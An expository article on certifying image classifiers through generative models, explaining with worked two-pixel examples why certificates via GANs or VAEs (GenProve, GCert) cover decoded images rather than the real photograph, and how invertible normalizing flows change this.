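# Invertible Generators and Normalizing Flows for Certifying Real Test Images

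## What a certificate through a generator says about a real image

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "smiling" or "stop sign". Robustness certification means trying to prove that the label stays the same when the picture changes in some specified way. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) point out in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* that most of the early work dealt with invisible changes, in which each pixel value may move by a tiny amount. Many important changes are visible, such as when a head turns, a road sign comes closer or the light fades. Nobody has a short formula in pixel values for all the resulting pictures, so since about 2019 researchers have taken them from a generative model, a network trained to produce images, and extended the proof to cover that network as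 well.

A proof of this kind holds for the images the generative model can produce, and a real photograph is usually not one of them. Normalizing flows are generative models with an exact inverse, so the proof can be built around the photograph itself.

### Classifiers, certificates and bounds

Let f denote the classifier and x an image, represented as a list of pixel values (three per pixel for color). Many classifiers compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. With only two labels, a classifier can compute a single score and choose the label by its sign. A certificate is a proof that f returns the same label for every input in a set. Some certificates are statistical, which means they rely on random sampling and have a small, stated chance of error.

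Mirman and colleagues write the property to prove as f[X] ⊆ Y, meaning that the network f maps every input in the set X to an output in the set Y of acceptable ones. Testing cannot prove this because X usually contains infinitely many images, but bound propagation can. The verifier starts with a set that contains X. For each layer in turn, it computes a set that contains every output the layer can produce from the previous set. If the final set lies inside Y, the property holds.

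In the simplest version, interval arithmetic, the verifier keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each number. If a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 3 and 5, then a − b lies between −4 and −1. This is fast but ignores how numbers depend on one another. For example, a − a is always 0, but the same rule gives the range from −1 to 1. Bounds that are too wide never produce a false certificate, but they can stop the verifier from proving a property that holds, so a failed attempt does not show that the property is false.

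### Generators, encoders and latent sets

A generator G is a network that turns a vector z, the latent code, into an image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. This training does not provide a direct way to find a code for a given image.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder E, which maps an image x to a code, and a generator G, usually called the decoder, which maps the code back to an image. Training reduces the reconstruction error, the difference between x and G(E(x)). Strictly, the encoder returns a distribution over codes. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes its usual form as a mean vector and a spread, and E(x) here denotes the mean. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the spread is used because a plain autoencoder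 can leave its latent space so irregular that a randomly chosen code decodes to a poor image.

A normalizing flow has as many latent numbers as the image has pixel values, and each of its layers can run backwards. Its encoder is therefore the exact inverse of G and needs no separate training. A flow also turns a simple distribution over codes, the base distribution, into a distribution over images with a computable density.

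The certificate ranges over a set of codes, the latent set Z. Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, use a straight segment between the codes of two pictures, an interval along latent coordinates trained to control one attribute, or a box around the code of one picture. The images that G produces from Z form the decoded set, G(Z).

A generator is useful here because a very simple Z can represent a very complicated set of pictures. A segment between the codes of a face and its mirror image decodes to a head turning from one side to the other. In pixel space those pictures lie on a bent curve, and any convex region containing both ends also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which looks like a double exposure rather than a head. Mirman and colleagues give this as the reason the standard convex methods fail on such sets.

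Using a generator also reduces the number of input dimensions the verifier has to search. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the generator takes 5 numbers and returns a 32 × 32 grayscale image, so the verifier searches 5 dimensions instead of 1,024. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) described replacing the camera with a generator as the state of the art for controllers that steer by camera.

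### What the certificate covers

Joining G to f gives a single network that runs from codes to labels, and the usual certificate has the form

for every z in Z, f(G(z)) = c,

where c is some fixed label. Read as a claim about images, this means that f returns c on the decoded set G(Z). It covers a real image x only if x lies in G(Z), that is, only if some code in Z decodes to x exactly. Being close is not enough, since the proof contains no step that leads from a decoded image to its neighbors.

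Some certificates do not need to cover real photographs. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, define a classifier's global robustness over random noise fed to a generator, so the definition involves no photographs. The problem arises when someone computes a certificate starting from a photograph and assumes it holds for that photograph. A lemma for GCert, the method of *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023), states that the certification is sound exactly when both the underlying verifier and the latent segment are sound, and the segment must include the latent points of all the altered inputs. A certificate that starts from a photograph with no latent point therefore cannot be sound for that photograph. Hanspal and Lomuscio object to the whole encoder-decoder approach for the same reason, because it does not check the original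 image unless the decoder exactly inverts the encoder.

A two-pixel example shows how badly this can go wrong. An image is a pair (x1, x2), the classifier's score is x2 − 0.5·x1, and the label is positive when the score is above 0. The real image x = (1.0, 0.6) has a score of 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, so its label is positive.

Now suppose the decoder has a single latent number, G(z) = (z, 0.4z). Its outputs form a straight line through the origin, and x lies above it. The closest generated image has code z = (1.0 + 0.4 × 0.6)/1.16 = 1.069, which decodes to (1.069, 0.428), at a distance of 0.186 from x. Let Z be all codes within 0.2 of this one, from 0.869 to 1.269. The score of a decoded image is 0.4z − 0.5z = −0.1z, which is negative throughout Z. The certificate is valid because every image in the decoded set has a negative label, but the real image has a positive label.

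A correct proof centered on the best available code for x therefore gives the wrong answer about x. The decision boundary runs between the photograph and its reconstruction, and a certificate restricted to the line cannot detect it. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, name the two distances involved. In-distribution robustness is the distance to the nearest generated image with a different label. Unconstrained robustness is the distance to the nearest image of any kind with a different label, so it is never larger. From the reconstruction at (1.069, 0.428), the label changes along the line only past the origin, 1.15 away, but off the line it changes at a distance of 0.096. A certificate through the generator concerns the distance of 1.15. The distance that matters for x is 0.096, and the reconstruction error of 0.186 is about twice that.

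### Why better training does not put the photograph in the set

Almost any other choice of x would also miss the decoder's outputs, because they form a line in a plane and a line has no area. If real images come from any distribution that has a density over the plane, a new one lands on the line with probability zero. Training can change the line's slope, but a slope of 0.6, which would take it through (1.0, 0.6), would make it miss (1.0, 0.5).

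The same holds in higher dimensions, but it needs a proof, because having few latent numbers does not by itself make the set of outputs thin. A Peano curve, for example, is a continuous function of one number that fills an entire square. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved a lemma about generators made of affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a constant) and standard pointwise nonlinearities, either rectifiers or smooth increasing functions. It states that everything such a network can produce lies in a countable union of surfaces whose dimension is at most the number of latent numbers. If that number is smaller than the number of pixel values, the outputs have measure zero (the general term for having no area or volume) in image space. The lemma holds for any weights, so it holds however long the training lasts.

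A set of measure zero can still contain photographs, because photographs might themselves lie on a thin surface, and the generator might have learned that surface. Arjovsky and Bottou think that real images concentrate on something low-dimensional. Shannon (2020) disagrees in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, arguing that because of sensor noise and dithering, real images lie close to a thin surface but almost never on one, and that no image is strictly impossible. On Shannon's account, the set of all generator outputs therefore has probability zero under the real data. Shannon's example is a GAN with 512 latent numbers and roughly 3 million output values.

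The conclusion for certification is much the same even if real images do fill a thin surface. Arjovsky and Bottou show that if two such surfaces each receive a small random shift, then with probability one they either miss each other or cross in a set of lower dimension, as two sheets of paper cross in a line. Nearly every point of the data surface then still lies outside the generator's range. The random shifts are a convenient assumption, since training pulls one surface towards the other. Even so, training rewards closeness, which does not guarantee the exact match in every pixel that coverage requires.

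For stored images, whose pixel values are whole numbers, counting gives the same result as the argument about measure. A code of 512 numbers at 32 bits each has 16,384 bits, so the generator can produce at most 2 to the power 16,384 different images. If sensor noise can flip only the last bit of each of 3 million values, a single scene can still yield 2 to the power 3 million different photographs, almost none of which has a code.

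*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) states that its guarantees hold for the images its generator can make, and that the generator is unlikely to reproduce the training images exactly. The paper therefore measures how far each training image lies from the closest generated one. These distances are useful to know, but they do not extend the guarantees to the training images.

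On face photographs of 64 × 64 pixels, Hanspal and Lomuscio report reconstruction errors between 0.051 and 0.064 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1, or six to eight gray levels out of 255. They tested decoders of three depths, and the deepest did slightly better than the others. Errors of this size are hard to see, but they may still affect a classifier. *Stable Attribute Group Editing for Reliable Few-shot Image Generation* (2023) compares classifiers trained on real pictures of animal faces with classifiers trained on a GAN's reconstructions of the same pictures. The reconstructions look very similar to the originals, but accuracy fell from 55.38 percent to between 44.26 and 50.27 percent, depending on the method used to find the codes. This experiment measures lost information, not flipped labels, so it doesn't show how often a certificate would be wrong. It is still evidence against treating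 the reconstruction as a stand-in for the photograph.

One way to allow for the reconstruction error is to add random noise at every level of the generator, including its output, as Shannon recommends. There are then more random inputs than pixel values, and every image becomes possible. For a certificate, Z must also range over the noise, which makes the set to verify larger. The other way to handle the error is to use a generator with an exact inverse.

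### Two round trips

"The encoder inverts the decoder" can mean two things, and papers on the subject often require only one of them. One is the image round trip, where encoding an image and decoding the result returns the original image (G(E(x)) = x). The other is the code round trip, where decoding a code and encoding the result returns the original code (E(G(z)) = z).

The code round trip can be exact when the image round trip is not, and vice versa. Suppose the two-pixel decoder is paired with the encoder that picks the closest point on the line, E(x) = (x1 + 0.4·x2)/1.16. Every code then returns unchanged, since (z + 0.16z)/1.16 = z, but the image (1.0, 0.6) returns as (1.069, 0.428). The reverse happens for one-pixel images with the generator G(z1, z2) = z1 + z2, which has one more latent number than it needs, and the encoder E(x) = (x, 0). Every image returns unchanged, but the code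 (0.3, 0.4) returns as (0.7, 0). The dimension argument rules out only the image round trip, so a generator with few latent numbers may still satisfy the code round trip perfectly.

*Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports that a numerical search can invert GAN generators to arbitrary precision. This is consistent with everything above, because an image that the generator made has a latent code to find.

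Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, found that an ordinarily trained VAE does not reliably map its own decoded samples back to the codes they came from, even though it has a built-in encoder. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a colored digit, the image drifted. They explain that training constrains the encoder only on a finite set of training images, which leaves it unconstrained everywhere else, including on the decoder's own output. They add a term to the training objective that penalizes the mismatch. This helps the encoder recover the codes of decoded samples, but it does not place a photograph in the decoder's range.

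*Adversarial Feature Learning* (Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl, 2016) adds an encoder to a GAN to achieve both round trips, G(E(x)) = x and E(G(z)) = z. The discriminator receives either a real image with its code or a generated image with the code that produced it. It can tell which kind of pair it has unless E(x) = z and G(z) = x both hold for that pair, and substituting one equation into the other gives both round trips. The paper proves that the round trips hold almost everywhere at the optimum of training. But the optimum also requires generated images to have exactly the same distribution as real ones. If Shannon is right about sensor noise, a generator with fewer latent numbers than pixel values cannot reach that optimum. In the paper's experiments, the encoder and generator were approximate inverses but "rarely exact inverses".

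Which round trip a certificate needs depends on what the classifier takes as its input.

Suppose first that f works on pixels, as in the two-pixel example. The verifier checks f(G(z)) for all z in a set Z around E(x). The certificate covers x only if E(x) decodes to x, which is the image round trip. The code round trip is irrelevant because the computation never encodes a decoded image.

Other systems classify codes. They label an image x as h(E(x)), where h is a network that takes a code as input, and the certificate establishes that h(z) = c for every z in Z. It covers the real image if E(x) lies in Z, which is true by construction, even if G(E(x)) looks nothing like x. The claim about the neighbors, the decoded variants with a different skin tone or a turned head, can still fail. The system labels such a variant G(z) by encoding it and computing h(E(G(z))), so the certificate applies only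 if E(G(z)) lies in Z. The code round trip, E(G(z)) = z, guarantees this.

The theorem in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) assumes a generator with an exact inverse. The proof first uses this assumption to map each decoded variant of a face back to its own code, then derives the result about labels.

If E(G(z)) does not equal z, the certificate may not cover an image's decoded neighbors. For example, with the same decoder G(z) = (z, 0.4z) and the encoder E(x) = 1.2·x1, the image (1.0, 0.6) gets the code 1.2, and the certificate covers codes from 1.0 to 1.4. The decoded neighbor G(1.4) = (1.4, 0.56) gets the code 1.68, which is outside that range, so the certificate does not guarantee its label.

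Classifying codes from a lossy encoder makes it easy to cover real images because the encoder discards some of the differences between them. For example, the closest-point encoder gives (1.0, 0.6) and (1.069, 0.428) the same code, so no classifier of codes can tell them apart. Fawzi and colleagues study a similar construction, in which a new classifier finds the generated image nearest to the input and returns the label that a classifier f gives that image. At any generated image, the new classifier's unconstrained robustness is at least half the in-distribution robustness of f. To prove this, suppose that changing a generated image x by a distance r flips the new label. The generated image nearest to the changed image is at most r away from it, because x is itself a generated image at that distance. That nearest image is therefore at most 2r from x, and f gives the two different labels,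 so 2r is at least the in-distribution robustness of f.

That improves robustness, but the two-pixel example shows a drawback. The new classifier labels (1.0, 0.6) negative because the nearest generated image is negative. The certificate now covers the photograph, but the label it certifies differs from the original classifier's.

### The same two pixels with an exact inverse

With a second latent number, the decoder becomes G(z1, z2) = (z1, z2 + 0.4·z1). Codes with z2 = 0 decode to the old line, and z2 measures the height above it. The inverse subtracts the same amount, E(x1, x2) = (x1, x2 − 0.4·x1), so E(G(z)) = z and G(E(x)) = x for every z and x in the plane. A coupling layer has the same form, but a neural network computes the amount to add. Flows for photographs stack many such layers.

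The real image (1.0, 0.6) now has the code (1.0, 0.2), which decodes back to exactly that image. Consider the segment where z2 stays at 0.2 and z1 runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The score of a decoded image is z2 + 0.4·z1 − 0.5·z1 = 0.2 − 0.1·z1, which falls from 0.12 to 0.08 along the segment. Every image on the segment is therefore labeled positive, including the real image at its midpoint.

The inverse provides only coverage, so the verifier still has to find the proof. Interval arithmetic fails even in this example. It bounds x1 between 0.8 and 1.2 and x2 between 0.52 and 0.68 but ignores that the two rise together, so its bounds on the score, −0.08 and 0.28, include zero. A method that follows the segment itself gets the exact range because every step here is linear, unlike the layers of a real flow.

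The choice of Z also matters more now that the code can vary in another direction. If z2 may vary between 0.05 and 0.35, the code (1.2, 0.05) decodes to an image with score −0.07. The label then changes within the set, so no verifier, however precise, can certify it. If z2 is fixed, the certified set is again only a line in the plane. The line now passes through the photograph, but a second exposure with slightly different sensor noise, say (1.0, 0.61), has the code (1.0, 0.21) and lies outside the set.

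## GenProve: certifying images decoded by an autoencoder

The gap between an image and the nearest image its decoder can produce, shown in the two-pixel example, also exists in systems that work on real faces. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents GenProve, a verifier for changes that a generative model can make to a picture, such as turning a head or adding a mustache. In the 2020 preprint, Mirman and colleagues called the method ApproxLine.

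The procedure starts with one photograph of a face. The encoder turns the photograph and its mirror image into two codes, e1 and e2, and the latent set is the straight segment between them:

e1 + α·(e2 − e1), with α running from 0 to 1.

As α grows, the head in the decoded image turns. The classifier is an attribute detector with one output for each of 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young", and it predicts that an attribute is present when the corresponding output is positive. None of the attributes describes pose, so ideally the predictions stay the same for the whole turn.

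### Following a bent line through the layers

Any convex bound in pixel space would have to include the pixel average of the two endpoint images, so GenProve instead follows the curve of decoded images piece by piece.

This is possible because the decoder and the detector consist of affine maps and rectifiers (ReLUs), which replace every negative number with 0. An affine map sends a straight segment to a straight segment, so the verifier only has to compute where the two endpoints go. A rectifier bends a segment wherever one of its coordinates passes through 0. If the verifier first cuts the segment at those points, every piece stays straight, and after the last layer the pieces together form the exact set of outputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur published this method, ExactLine, in 2019.

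The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Mirman and colleagues note that this is a minor problem for classifiers alone but a serious one for generators, and that better generators produce more pieces. They therefore replace groups of short, neighboring pieces with boxes. The verifier propagates the boxes using interval arithmetic and still follows the remaining pieces exactly.

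The preprint illustrates this with images of two pixels. The decoder turns the latent segment into a chain of four straight pieces with corners at (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). To apply the rectifier that comes next, the verifier cuts the first and third pieces where their first coordinate is 0, at (0, 2.5) and (0, 4), and then sets negative coordinates to 0, which leaves six pieces. The first five lie close together and fit in one box, with the first coordinate between 0 and 1 and the second between 2 and 4.5. The verifier keeps this box and the long last piece from (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2), so it stores four points instead of seven. A single box around the whole chain would need only two points, but it would also contain (3.5, 4.5), which is far from the chain.

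For the large networks, the verifier looks for pieces to merge before each convolutional layer, but only in chains with more than 1,000 corners. Two settings control how long a boxed piece can be and how many pieces can be merged at once. If the graphics card runs out of memory, the verifier restarts with coarser settings. These choices affect only how tight the bounds are, because each box contains everything it replaces.

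### All of the segment, or a fraction of it

A deterministic guarantee requires every box and every piece to lie on the correct side of the detector's decision boundary, so one short stretch of the segment with a different label rules it out. The method therefore also offers a probabilistic guarantee, which bounds the fraction of the segment that has the desired label.

To compute it, the verifier weights each piece by the probability that a code chosen uniformly from the latent segment ends up there. In the example, the four original pieces have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. When the verifier cuts a piece, it divides the weight in proportion to length. An affine map keeps a uniform distribution on a segment uniform, so the weights pass through the layers unchanged. A box gets the sum of the weights of the pieces it replaces, here 0.6, but the verifier doesn't track how that probability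 is distributed inside it.

At the output, let p be the total weight of those parts of the straight pieces that have the desired label. Then

lower bound = p + the weights of all boxes entirely inside the desired region,

upper bound = p + the weights of all boxes that touch the desired region.

In the example, the whole box ends up inside the region, so the fraction is at least 0.6. The long piece lies partly outside the region. The verifier can cut it at the decision boundary and add the exact share of its 0.4 that has the desired label. The two bounds differ only when a box straddles the boundary, so here they are equal.

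"Probabilistic" refers to the random choice of a code, and the bounds hold with certainty. Sampling codes and counting labels would also give an interval for the fraction, but with some chance of error. In both cases, the fraction is a share of the latent segment's length. The decoded head may turn quickly on one part of the segment and slowly on another, so a value of 0.95 does not mean that the label is right for 95 percent of head angles. The fraction also does not measure how often the classifier labels real photographs correctly.

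### Faces, digits and one mustache

The main experiments by Mirman and colleagues use CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, at 64 × 64 pixels. The decoder has 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector has 24,676, so the verifier must analyze nearly 100,000 in total. Some of the autoencoders are VAEs. The others, called CycleAE, adapt CycleGAN, a pair of adversarially trained networks for translating one style of image into another. Both kinds have either 32 or 64 latent dimensions.

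The first test used a CycleAE and 100 pairs of photographs with matching attribute labels. It measured the fraction of the segment between two codes that keeps the attributes of the first endpoint, averaged over pairs and attributes. On a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, ApproxLine took under 30 seconds to produce bounds that were less than 0.002 apart on average. HZono, a convex method, was the fastest but proved nothing. The exact method often ran out of memory, and sampling at 99.99 percent confidence often hit the 60-second time limit.

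HZono sacrifices precision for speed, so its failure alone is weak evidence about convex methods in general. The preprint also tests two more precise convex methods, Zonotope and DeepZono. These need too much memory to run on the face networks, so they are tested on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They proved nothing on 100 pairs of digits, while the exact method succeeded on all of them but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. This is fairly strong support for the claim that the failures are due to convexity rather than loose bounds.

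For the turning head, Mirman and colleagues compared four autoencoders on a single photograph and its mirror image. Even with the worst autoencoder, the verifier proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed constant along the whole segment. Where it failed, the label did change somewhere on the segment, so loose bounds were not the cause. The upper and lower bounds on the fractions differed by less than 0.000003 and took 30 to 50 seconds to compute for each autoencoder.

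The mustache test also used one photograph. From 80,000 training images, Mirman and colleagues computed a direction in latent space that corresponds to "mustache", and they moved the photograph's code by twice that amount. The verifier proved that 30 of the 40 attributes hold all along the way, including "bald" and "young". The attribute "no beard" held on between 83.522 and 83.528 percent of the segment. (Whether "no beard" ought to be independent of a mustache is debatable.)

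Each test used only one face, so the results show that the method works at this size but not how often a classifier would pass. Hanspal and Lomuscio cite the 2021 paper, in which GenProve deterministically verified 23.8 percent of the queries for ConvMed, a model with 64,000 activations. This figure does not distinguish failures where the label really changes along the segment from failures where the bounds were too loose. Hanspal and Lomuscio attribute the difficulty mainly to the computation needed to pass the latent set through a useful decoder, and their own later method, which omits the decoder, is about ten times faster.

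### The photographs at the ends of the row

Mirman and colleagues show the interpolations in several rows of eleven pictures. In the row for the turning head, the first and eleventh pictures are the photograph and its mirror image, and the second and tenth are their reconstructions, G(e1) and G(e2). The certificate covers exactly the images decoded from the latent segment, which run from the second picture to the tenth, so it excludes the two photographs.

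How far outside depends on the autoencoder. For a VAE, the training objective itself explains why the distance is not zero. If μ and σ are the encoder's mean and spread for each latent number, training on an image x minimizes

average of ‖x − G(μ + σ·ε)‖² / (2s²) + ½ · sum of (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The average is over fresh random noise ε, and the sum is over the latent numbers. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the constant s sets its weight. The second term penalizes differences from the prior, the standard normal distribution that all codes together should follow. This penalty is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every latent number, in which case the code contains no information about the image.

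Part of the error comes from the small code. A 64 × 64 color image has 12,288 values, so each of the 32 latent numbers has to represent 384 values on average. Training reduces the average error most by using the latent numbers for features that affect many pixels, such as pose and lighting, so fine details such as single strands of hair are lost. CycleAE has the same limitation because its codes are equally short.

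The noise adds to the error. The decoder receives μ + σ·ε instead of μ, so the codes of similar photographs overlap, and one code may have come from any of several pictures. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of those pictures, weighted by how likely each one is. Averaging several sharp faces gives a slightly blurred face that matches none of them. Training cannot remove the noise, because the penalty contains −ln σ², which grows without limit as σ approaches 0. The penalty also pulls the means toward 0 and so toward each other, which increases the overlap.

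These two effects alone prevent exact reconstruction, even when the code is large enough to allow it. Suppose an image is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the code is also a single number. Let the encoder mean and the decoder both be multiplications by a constant, and let s² = 0.1. Setting the derivatives of the average loss to zero gives an optimal encoder mean of 0.949x, an optimal spread of 0.316 and an optimal decoder G(z) = 0.949z. The image 1.0 then gets the code 0.949, which decodes to 0.9. Every image shrinks by a tenth, so only the image 0 is reconstructed exactly.

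Further training would not help, because this is already the optimum. With s² = 0.01 the shrinkage falls to one percent, but no positive value of s removes it. The decoder can produce the image 1.0 from the code 1.054, but the trained encoder doesn't return that code. For a photograph, there is usually no code that reproduces the image exactly.

The preprint reports no reconstruction errors for its autoencoders. The closest measurements come from Hanspal and Lomuscio, who trained VAEs with 32 latent numbers for the same mirror-image task. At 128 × 128 pixels, the error was about eight or nine gray levels out of 255, slightly more than at 64 × 64. Larger decoders are only a limited remedy, since Hanspal and Lomuscio's verifier proved none of 100 queries through their deepest decoder at 64 × 64 pixels, which had about 200,000 activations.

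### What the proof establishes

For an attribute i, the deterministic guarantee of Mirman and colleagues for the turning head is the following, where f_i is the detector's output for that attribute:

for every α from 0 to 1, the sign of f_i(G(e1 + α·(e2 − e1))) equals the sign of f_i(G(e1)).

The encoder supplies the two codes, but this statement and its proof concern only the decoder and the detector. The result is therefore sound for its own specification, no matter how inexact the reconstruction is. A bad encoder would produce uninteresting endpoints, but the claim about the images between them would still be true.

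The photograph does not appear in the statement either, and even the label comes from the reconstruction. Suppose the detector finds eyeglasses in the photograph, but the decoder has blurred them away. The reference label is now "no eyeglasses", and the verifier may prove "no eyeglasses" for the entire turn. The mustache test is safer in this respect because it takes the reference label from the dataset's annotation of the photograph, so a reconstruction with the wrong label would count as a failure.

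Running the detector once on the photograph would also catch such a mismatch. If the two labels agree, the photograph has the same label as all the certified images. One could even connect the photograph to the certified curve by extending the proof to the straight line in pixel space between the photograph and its reconstruction, because the same method can follow a segment through the detector alone. But the proof would still not cover the pictures a user presumably cares about, which show this particular photograph with the head turned a little, including the hair and background that the decoder dropped.

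Hanspal and Lomuscio describe how this can mislead. If the decoder cannot express the variations of some attribute, or the encoder gives them all the same code, the decoded images never show that variation. Verification may then make the classifier seem insensitive to it without having tested this. They also point out that the latent set may leave out some of the intended variations. For the turning head, a real photograph taken at an intermediate angle may have a code that is not on the segment.

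The 2020 preprint shows the reconstructions next to the originals but does not discuss the difference between them. Mirman and colleagues say the method can verify a generator given a trusted detector, a detector given a trusted generator, or, if neither is trusted, the consistency of the two networks with each other. The consistency claim needs no further assumption, because it concerns only what the two networks do together. To use the certificate as evidence about a detector on real faces, one has to trust the generator, which includes trusting that the detector treats a photograph and its reconstruction alike.

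## GCert and runway images: finding a real picture inside a GAN

Unlike the autoencoders in GenProve, a GAN has no encoder. Certifying a classifier with a GAN therefore requires either searching for a photograph's latent code or making a claim that doesn't involve photographs.

### Claims about generated pictures only

Fijalkow and Gupta took the second option. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, they begin with an ideal requirement, that a classifier correctly label every real image of a category and every perturbed version of it. Nobody can list all real images, so they train one GAN per category and let its output stand in for them. For handwritten eights, a classifier f is (ε, δ)-robust if

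P( f(G8(z′)) = 8 for every z′ within ε of z ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where G8 generates eights and z is random noise from a normal distribution. The same must hold for the other nine digits. Here ε is a distance between noise vectors, so the pictures from one ball of noise can differ by more than ε in their pixels.

Checking the definition requires drawing about 10,000 noise vectors, enough to estimate the probability to within about one percentage point, and running a verifier on the ball around each. In 2019, each run took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes. At 30 seconds per run, 10,000 runs take three and a half days for a single digit, and Fijalkow and Gupta judged the check infeasible.

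Fijalkow and Gupta instead measured a weaker property, the share of generated digits that the classifier labels as intended. Three classifiers of increasing size all scored above 99.7 percent on the real test images of MNIST. On digits from a GAN trained on the same data, they scored 98.9 to 99.4 percent. On digits from a GAN also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted copies, they scored only 92.8 to 93.8 percent, so the choice of training data clearly matters. Some of these errors may come from the generator, since five people who looked at 100 generated digits misread four of them or judged them to be rubbish. Fijalkow and Gupta also trained two GANs on separate sets of digits and got nearly the same scores from both, so it seems to matter little which particular digits are in the training sample.

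*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still uses certificates for generated pictures to compare ordinary classifiers with concept bottleneck models. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-readable attributes of a picture, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then derives the label from them. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to a latent code 1,000 times, decode every noisy code and count the labels. If one label wins clearly enough, then with 95 percent confidence the majority label stays the same for all codes within a computable distance. On birds, the ordinary classifier generally had the larger certified distances. On RIVAL-10, an easier dataset of ten object classes, the distances were almost identical.

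The certified points in this study are generated images, and each certificate is centered on a code z. The evaluation uses only generated images on which both models agree, and it takes their shared prediction as the reference label. According to one sentence in the setup, the RIVAL-10 results come from a test set of real photographs, which is hard to reconcile with the rest. Zhang and colleagues warn that results may differ for real inputs outside the generator's range. This limitation is tolerable when comparing two classifiers, because both are tested on the same images, but the results would not support a claim about a particular photograph of a bird.

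### GCert: image changes as latent directions

GCert is meant to prove claims about particular images. Yuanyuan Yuan, Shuai Wang and Zhendong Su presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023, in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*. Their stated goal is to take an input image x and prove that a neural network f satisfies f(x) = f(x′) for every image x′ that a given change to x can produce, such as a rotation of up to 30 degrees.

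GCert represents the change as a direction in latent space. If z is the code of x and s is a direction of length 1, the altered images are

x′ = G(z + t·s), with t running from 0 to some maximum.

GCert's latent set is a segment, as in GenProve, but GCert needs only one picture. Yuan, Wang and Su object that GenProve needs a picture at each end of the segment, so certifying a classifier against a dog standing up would require a second photograph of the same dog. They add that a segment between two faces can change more than intended, for example the person's gender as well as the angle of the head.

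Their method therefore places two requirements on the generator. One is independence, which means that moving along s changes only the intended property. To find such directions, they compute the Jacobian J(z), a table of how fast each pixel value changes with each latent number. For a small step Δ, the image changes by about J(z)·Δ. They then split JᵀJ into a part with few independent directions and a remainder that they treat as noise. A singular value decomposition of the first part gives a set of perpendicular directions that alter the image and others that leave it nearly unchanged. For a local edit, such as closing the eyes, they take a direction that alters the eye region and keep only the component that leaves the rest of the image alone. A StyleGAN for 256 × 256 face images had about 35 directions that changed the whole image, while a generator of 32 × 32 images had between two and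 four.

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent in meaning. The Jacobian also describes the generator only near z, while the segment can run far from z. The evidence for independence is example pictures and some measurements on digits. For instance, rotating a digit left its size and position unchanged.

Continuity means that the picture changes steadily along the segment, neither jumping nor standing still. Formally, the distance between two images must lie between 1/C and C times the distance between their codes, for some constant C. To get there, GCert briefly retrains the generator. It picks two random codes and a third that lies a fraction λ of the way from the first to the second, and penalizes the difference between the third image and the blend

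(1 − λ)·(first image) + λ·(second image).

(The printed formula has a minus sign before the first term, which is presumably a misprint because it would push the first image toward zero when λ = 0.) On its own, this penalty would favor the double exposures that Mirman and colleagues wanted to avoid. Training also keeps the original objective, which counteracts this because a discriminator can learn to detect double exposures. Over 10,000 inputs, the measured C was between 2 and 5, depending on the dataset.

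### Is the certificate about x or about G(z)?

According to GCert's lemma, the certificate is sound only if the segment contains the codes of all altered inputs. Yuan, Wang and Su derive this containment from continuity. If the segment missed an altered image, two different codes would have to give the same image, which the lower bound 1/C rules out. They assume that every altered image has a code, which is true by their definition, since altered images are those G produces as the code moves along s. A real photograph of the same scene, rotated by 10 degrees, is therefore an altered image only if G happens to produce it.

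The original photograph has the same problem. GCert's algorithm takes an image x and contains the line z ← G⁻¹(x), which treats the generator as invertible. A footnote calls this mapping "straightforward and well-studied" and adds that conventional generative models allow it by design, citing the VAE and Glow. This is true of Glow, but a VAE supplies a code that usually does not decode to x. GCert's experiments use neither model, only five types of GAN. After that line, the proof does not use x and analyzes f(G(·)) on the segment. Yuan, Wang and Su call G(z) "the original image", and the conference slides label it the original input.

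The stated goal is thus to certify x, but the proof applies to G(z). Yuan, Wang and Su report no reconstruction errors, so we can't tell how far G(z) is from x. They do note that GCert cannot certify an edit that was absent from the generator's training data, and they suggest fine-tuning the generator on images with that edit.

Their results are best read as describing generated pictures. On MNIST, they used the exact segment-following method to record how far they could rotate a digit before its label changed. Averaged over 100 test digits, a plain three-layer network tolerated 41.1 degrees, and a six-layer network trained on digits with added rotations and other geometric changes tolerated 90 degrees. Each certification took one to four seconds. A GAN can imitate digits this simple quite closely, so the averages would probably change little with the real digits, though this doesn't guarantee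 the result for any single digit.

For face recognition, the classifier decides whether two photographs show the same person, and GCert alters one of them. In 100 pairs at 64 × 64 pixels, the classifier's answer stayed the same on at least 97.6 percent of the segment when the head turned. For changes to the eyes, such as closing them or adding glasses, the share was between 60.3 and 69.7 percent.

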